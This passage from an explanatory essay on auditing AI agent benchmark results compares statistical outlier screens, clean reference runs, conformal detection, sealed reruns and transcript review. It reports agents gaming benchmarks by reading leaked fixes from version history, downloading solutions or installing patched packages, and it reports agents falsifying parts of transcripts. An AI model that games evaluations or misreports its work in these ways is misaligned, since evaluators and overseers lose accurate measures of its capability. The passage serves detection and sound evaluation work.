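One could reply that a flag only selects a transcript for someone to read. Iglewicz and Hoaglin take a similar view, and insist on formal, conservative rules only when values will be discarded.

This reply holds only if the reading doesn't take too long. The experts who checked transcripts for Vaghasiya and colleagues took nearly 11 minutes per task. If each of the 44 honest batches flagged by the fixed cutoff led to one needless reading of a single task, the total would be about 8 hours. If each reading covered a run of 95 tasks, as on LiveMCPBench, the total would be about 750 hours, or 19 working weeks. Controlling the false discovery rate would reduce those 750 hours to about 34. AI reviewers could do a first pass, but they would make mistakes too.

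The reply fails altogether if the auditor excludes flagged runs without reading them. In the two-peaked example, the agent's true average is 28. If three runs in a batch of ten find the strategy and the auditor removes them, the average falls to 10. If the evaluation measures a dangerous capability, those three runs are the best evidence that the agent has it. Even checks designed to detect cheating can flag honest runs, as the score-gap check in the airline-delay study did with two compliant runs.

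Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend keeping outliers in the analysis unless their cause is clear, even if they look like errors. They also suggest recording every outlier with its cause, if known, and, in borderline cases, analysing the data with and without the suspect values. For an AI evaluation, that would mean publishing the average with and without the suspect runs until someone has read the transcripts.

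An auditor can use different standards for different decisions. At a false discovery rate of 10%, about one flagged batch in ten would be honest. That rate may be reasonable for choosing which batches to read, if reviewers have enough time, but it is too high for a public accusation.

### When a single-case screen is the better choice

With three runs, a robust screen has no advantage over Grubbs's test. Grubbs's test and the median/MAD screen both depend only on the ratio of the two gaps between adjacent scores, so they flag exactly the same batches if the auditor calibrates them to the same false-alarm rate.

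In larger batches, single-case screens are better when anomalies are likely to be isolated, such as occasional crashes that each affect one run. If scores are roughly normal, Grubbs's test keeps its chosen false-alarm rate even in small batches and estimates the spread more precisely than robust screens do. *On the false discovery rates of a frequentist* finds a similar drawback of robustness in a simpler problem, where testing with the median instead of the mean leads to more false discoveries.

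*Universal Outlier Hypothesis Testing via Mean- and Median-Based Tests* (2026) shows that the choice between the two kinds of test depends on the share of outliers. Its simulations measured how well the tests identified which of 500 data sequences came from a different distribution, with these outliers making up 5% to 50% of the sequences. The mean-based test performed worst unless that share was small.

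The auditor also needs enough runs for the number of anomalies that might occur together. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) proposes using the z-score ceiling to decide whether a sample is too small. For the three-standard-deviation rule, the ceiling first exceeds 3 at 11 runs for one anomaly, 21 for two equal anomalies and 31 for three, so these are bare minimums. If a shared leak could affect more runs than the batch size allows for, a calibrated robust screen is safer despite its false alarms.

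## What can an auditor do when most runs are anomalous?

If most runs in a batch are anomalous, an auditor cannot tell from the scores alone which runs are clean. The auditor needs evidence from outside the batch's scores, such as runs known to be clean, a rerun without access to the suspected source of answers, or the transcripts. Each of these takes more work than an outlier screen and still misses some kinds of anomaly.

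### Why no screen of the scores can settle it

Suppose three clean runs score 60, 61 and 63, and seven runs contaminated by leaked answers score 74, 75, 75, 75, 76, 76 and 77. The median is 75 and the scaled MAD is 1.48. The clean runs have robust z-scores of −10.1, −9.4 and −8.1, so the screen flags all three. The contaminated runs all have z-scores within 1.35 of zero, so they pass. The share of contaminated runs is above the 50% breakdown point, so the median falls among their scores.

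A better estimator would not help, because the same ten scores could come from seven honest runs and three that lost about 14 points to a crashed tool. The excess-spread test would give the same result in both cases. An auditor can often reasonably assume that the larger group is honest, but not always, since at least half of the models tried to cheat on seven of the 23 Cybench tasks described earlier.

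If a leak adds 14 points to all ten scores, even the excess spread disappears, because the median also rises by 14 points and every residual stays the same. A leak could have had this effect on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks in a command-line terminal. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that one company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program. Every run of that agent carried the same solutions, so repeated runs could have had similar scores.

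### Clean reference runs

A clean reference replaces both the centre and the scale. Suppose the auditor has *m* runs of the same agent that are known to be honest, with mean $\bar{x}_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$. A new run with score *x* has the statistic

$$t=\frac{x-\bar{x}_0}{s_0\sqrt{1+1/m}},$$

which follows a t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom if honest scores are normal. The term 1/*m* allows for the uncertainty in the reference mean. The runs under suspicion do not enter the calculation of the centre or the scale, so they cannot mask one another, whatever their share of the batch.

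An auditor can use the eight ordinary runs from the earlier examples as the reference. They have a mean of 61.5 and a standard deviation of 1.20. The seven cheating runs then have statistics of 9.9 or more, and the three honest runs have statistics within 1.2 of zero. A limit of 4.03 gives a 5% chance of any false alarm among ten runs, and with that limit the test flags all seven cheating runs and none of the honest ones.

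A small reference is much less useful. If the reference standard deviation stays at 1.20, a run must lie 3.9 points from the reference mean to exceed the limit when the reference has 20 clean runs, 5.1 points when it has eight, and 19.4 points when it has three. With three clean runs, the test would miss all seven cheating runs.

The auditor also has to make sure that the reference runs are clean, and could do so by reading their transcripts or producing them in a sealed environment. An unremarkable score is not enough, because one rule-breaking run in the airline-delay study scored below the starting program. The reference runs need the same model version, resources and settings as the suspect runs, or the test will flag harmless differences in conditions as anomalies. Alternating reference and suspect runs over the same days would reduce the risk that a provider's change to the model affects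 only one group.

### Conformal detection

With enough clean runs, the auditor can drop the assumption that honest scores are normal. Conformal outlier detection compares ranks instead. The auditor first chooses a measure of how suspicious a run looks, *s*(*X*), without using the reference runs. When screening for cheating, this could simply be the run's score. With *n* reference runs $X_1,\dots,X_n$, the conformal p-value of a new run is

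$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(X_i)\ge s(X_{n+1})\}}{n+1}.$$

If the new run comes from the same process as the reference runs, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that $\hat p$ is at most α is therefore no more than α, whether the distribution of honest scores is normal, skewed or two-peaked.

This approach requires a large reference set. With *n* clean reference runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n*+1), which is 11% for eight runs. Testing at the 5% level requires at least 19 clean runs, and testing at the 1% level requires at least 99. To limit the chance of any false alarm among ten suspect runs to 5%, the auditor would need 199.

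A set that large may contain some undetected cheating. Suppose five of 99 reference runs cheated and got perfect scores. A new run that cheats in the same way ties with them, so its p-value is at least 6/100, and a test at the 5% level cannot flag it. This masking comes from the runs' ranks and doesn't depend on an inflated standard deviation. If the cheating runs' scores differ, a new one may still outrank enough of them to be flagged. With ten of them in the reference set, all scoring above the honest runs, it would have a 5 in 11 chance of being flagged.

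Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, calculated how contamination affects false alarms. With $n_0$ ordinary and $n_1$ anomalous reference points, an ordinary new point satisfies

$$P(\hat p\le\alpha)\le\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\left(1-\alpha-E[\hat F_1(\hat Q)]\right),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the cutoff that the reference set implies and $\hat F_1(\hat Q)$ is the share of its anomalous points at or below that cutoff. Take 95 honest reference runs and four cheating runs that outscore them all. At a nominal 5% level, the bound is 0.05 − (4/96) × 0.95, or about 1%. The test has become stricter than the auditor intended, so it flags fewer honest runs but also fewer dishonest ones.

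*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for particle physics, where traces of a new signal can leak into the data that physicists use as background. The paper describes the method as failing safe, because contamination reduces sensitivity without producing false discoveries. That suits an auditor who mainly wants to avoid false accusations, but it is less reassuring for one who wants to know whether a score is real.

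The protection also depends on the anomalous reference runs looking suspicious. If 20 of the 99 reference runs had crashed and scored very low, a screen for high scores would flag 6.25% of honest runs at the nominal 5% level.

#### Cleaning the reference set

Deleting the most suspicious reference points without checking them also removes normal ones and makes the cutoff too low. Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, which has someone check the *m* most suspicious points and deletes only those found to be anomalous. They tested it with 50 checks on six sets of images, in which the outliers came from a different collection than the normal images. The table gives their average results at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, with detection rates as multiples of the rate with the uncleaned reference.

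| Anomalous share of the reference | Detection rate, Label-Trim | Detection rate, perfectly clean reference | False alarms if the top points are deleted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.7% |
| 3% | 1.52 | 1.55 | 2.7% |
| 5% | 1.79 | 1.96 | 3.6% |

Label-Trim recovered most of the lost detections while keeping false alarms at or below about 1%. Applying the same 50 checks to a small random sample and using only its clean members as the reference detected nothing at the 1% level, because the smallest possible p-value with 50 points is about 2%.

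The method suits large reference sets with a little contamination. Its guarantee holds only if the number of checks, *m*, is at most α(*n*+1), so 50 checks at the 1% level need about 5,000 reference points. An auditor with 99 reference runs and a 5% level could check only five. Checking 50 single-task transcripts would take about nine hours at the pace of the experts who read transcripts for Vaghasiya and colleagues. If most of the available runs are anomalous, the auditor would have to check nearly all of them, and might do better to produce new clean runs. Bashari and colleagues advise treating doubtful points as ordinary, which protects against false alarms but catches fewer anomalies.

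### Rerunning with the suspected route closed

A controlled rerun tests the same system on the same tasks after closing the suspected route to the answers. The auditor compares the rerun's average with the original batch's, so a majority of anomalous runs makes the difference larger. In the ten-run example, the batch average is 71.2. If eight runs in a sealed environment averaged 61.5 with a standard deviation of 1.20, the difference would be 9.7 points, or 4.4 standard errors. If all ten original runs had gained 14 points, no screen of the batch could have detected the gain, but the rerun would show a difference of about 14 points.

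The coding company Cursor ran such a test in 2026 on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, two benchmarks in which agents fix real bugs in public software. The bugs already have published fixes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes two changes to the test environment. Cursor replaced each project's version history with a single starting version, so that agents could not read later fixes, and restored the original history only for scoring. It also blocked internet access except to approved sites that distribute software packages.

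On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Chance is unlikely to explain these drops. If each score came from one attempt at each of 731 tasks, the drop for Opus 4.8 would be nearly seven standard errors, even if the two tests were independent and had as much random variation as possible.

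Repeating the original test would not have revealed the problem. With 731 independent tasks and a pass rate of 87.1%, the standard deviation between runs is at most 1.2 points. The scores from ten repeats would have clustered around 87%, all inflated by about 14 points.

Cursor also had an AI auditor read 731 of Opus 4.8's transcripts without knowing which attempts had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts, which account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. The model scored 73.0% in the sealed environment, but would have scored about 32% if it could not have solved any of those tasks by itself. It could therefore apparently solve around three-quarters of them without looking up the fix. An auditor would greatly underestimate what the model can do by changing every retrieved pass to a fail, and overestimate it by leaving the scores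 alone.

However, cheating may not explain the whole drop in the rerun, because agents also lost documentation and other legitimate help from the internet. Claude Opus 4.6's scores fell by less than one point on both benchmarks, so the sealed environment was not much harder for that model, although a newer model might make more legitimate use of the internet. Jain also notes that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

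Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a model, Composer 2.5, that competes with Opus, and in its post it recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and it fell from ninth to last among 18 model settings on SWE-bench Multilingual.

#### Routes that remain open

Some leaks can survive the closure, and the rerun then underestimates the inflation. Hamin and Edelman report that agents in CAISI's tests used package managers to install the latest version of the software they were supposed to repair, then read the corrected code. A list of approved package sites could leave this route open, depending on which versions it allows. Poolside, another developer of coding models, describes a similar problem in its post *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Removing the leaked version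 history from the test environment exposed further layers of cheating, and Poolside concluded that patching benchmarks could not stop the deepest of them.

Blocking a more specific route makes the comparison easier to interpret but leaves agents more alternatives. According to Hamin and Edelman, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked only Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Agents could still have found answers elsewhere, so the lower score may still have been inflated.

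The auditor should also avoid making other changes at the same time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. A new version that both repaired faulty tasks and closed a leak could leave the average score unchanged, even if each change had a large effect.

### Reading transcripts

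A transcript reviewer judges each run against the rules instead of against the other runs. The reviewer can therefore identify the runs that cheated, in principle even if all of them did. Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts for all passing attempts, has an AI judge read them, and gives a score of zero to attempts that exploited a loophole. It changed the scores to zero for several attempts in which an agent called ForgeCode had downloaded a solution from the internet and copied it into its own instruction file before starting work.

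Reading is slow because the evidence can be a tiny part of a transcript. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a collection of 169 transcripts in which AI agents cheated while doing research tasks. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating. The researchers planted the cheating in 128 of them because agents rarely cheated when the instructions prohibited it, so the collection doesn't show how often cheating occurs.

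AI judges make the reading faster, but a judge that does not recognise an exploit may miss it in every run. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case where an agent had searched a project's version history for the correct fix. The judge called the search "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing that exploit. Agreement between a judge's verdicts is therefore not evidence that the batch is clean.

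Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing explicit criteria for the behaviour in question, then comparing the judge's labels with human labels on transcripts not used to develop the criteria. They also advise counting how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed attempts. If nearly all the cheating is in failed attempts, it has done little to inflate the score.

One objection is that AI judges need evaluating too, which leads to an endless series of judges. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour is much easier than completing a long task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still judge transcripts competently. They also argue that reading a few transcripts closely is more informative than spending the same money on extra runs. Their reply is convincing for known exploits, but the judge's mistake about the version history shows that it is weaker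 for new ones.

Transcripts can also reveal faults that lower every run's score. Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, which simulates customer-service conversations. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or on which stronger agents did relatively worse. After checking by hand, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average chance of passing a task five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Starting the search with tasks that agents failed would explain part of that low average, but the reviewers identified specific faults in each excluded task.

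Transcripts can be unreliable too. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined transcripts from a security incident at OpenAI and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them.

### Searching across many transcripts

An AI judge needs some description of what to look for. Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, instead looks for actions that one group of runs takes more often than others:

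1. It divides each transcript into individual actions, such as a command.
2. A language model summarises each action without the details of the particular task, so that searches for a function in two different programs get similar summaries.
3. The tool converts the summaries to numbers and places them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
4. For each group, it estimates how densely the group's actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
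5. A person reads examples from the areas where the difference is largest and decides whether anything is wrong.

The groups can be different models on one benchmark, or one model under different conditions. With *K* groups, the difference for group *g* at point *p* is

$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\ne g}\hat f_{g'}(p),$$

where $\hat f_g$ is the group's estimated density. The difference has no cutoff and is not a statistical test. It only determines what people read first.

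Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed exploit. The table compares Hodoscope's suggested order with a random order.

| Runs | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 on Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| iQuest-Coder on SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

The exploit on Commit0 was new, while those on ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench were already known. Commit0 tests whether agents can rewrite code removed from a software library. The original code was still in the version history, and MiniMax-M2.5 had copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history and repeated the test, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which is consistent with it having copied code instead of writing it in the first test.

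Four other models also lost about 12.5 points each. All the reported scores are close to multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the test had only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 would have lost five tasks and the other models two each. Chance could easily explain one model losing two tasks, but it is less likely to explain drops in all five models.

Thousands of harmless actions can hide an exploit much as other anomalies hide a masked run, but they do so by outnumbering it rather than by inflating the estimated scale. In the iQuest-Coder runs, only 79 of 4,006 actions read the version history, but they formed a visible cluster on the map because the other models rarely took that action.

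Comparing groups brings back a problem closer to masking. If all the models use an exploit equally often, each model matches the average of the others and the difference is zero. This happened in part on Commit0, where the scores of five models fell after the fix but the suspicious cluster stood out only for MiniMax-M2.5. An auditor could avoid the problem by comparing one model's transcripts from the open environment with its transcripts from a sealed one. An exploit that only the open environment allows would then stand out even if every run used it, but so would legitimate use of the internet, which the sealed runs would also lack.

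Using several methods together covers some of these gaps. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside did this when evaluating two of its own models. Poolside removed the leaked version histories from the benchmarks, ran an AI judge on all the evaluation transcripts and reviewed the results by hand. It reports no significant cheating. But it designed the judge to detect strategies it already knew about, so the result is better evidence that those strategies were absent than that the runs were free of every exploit.
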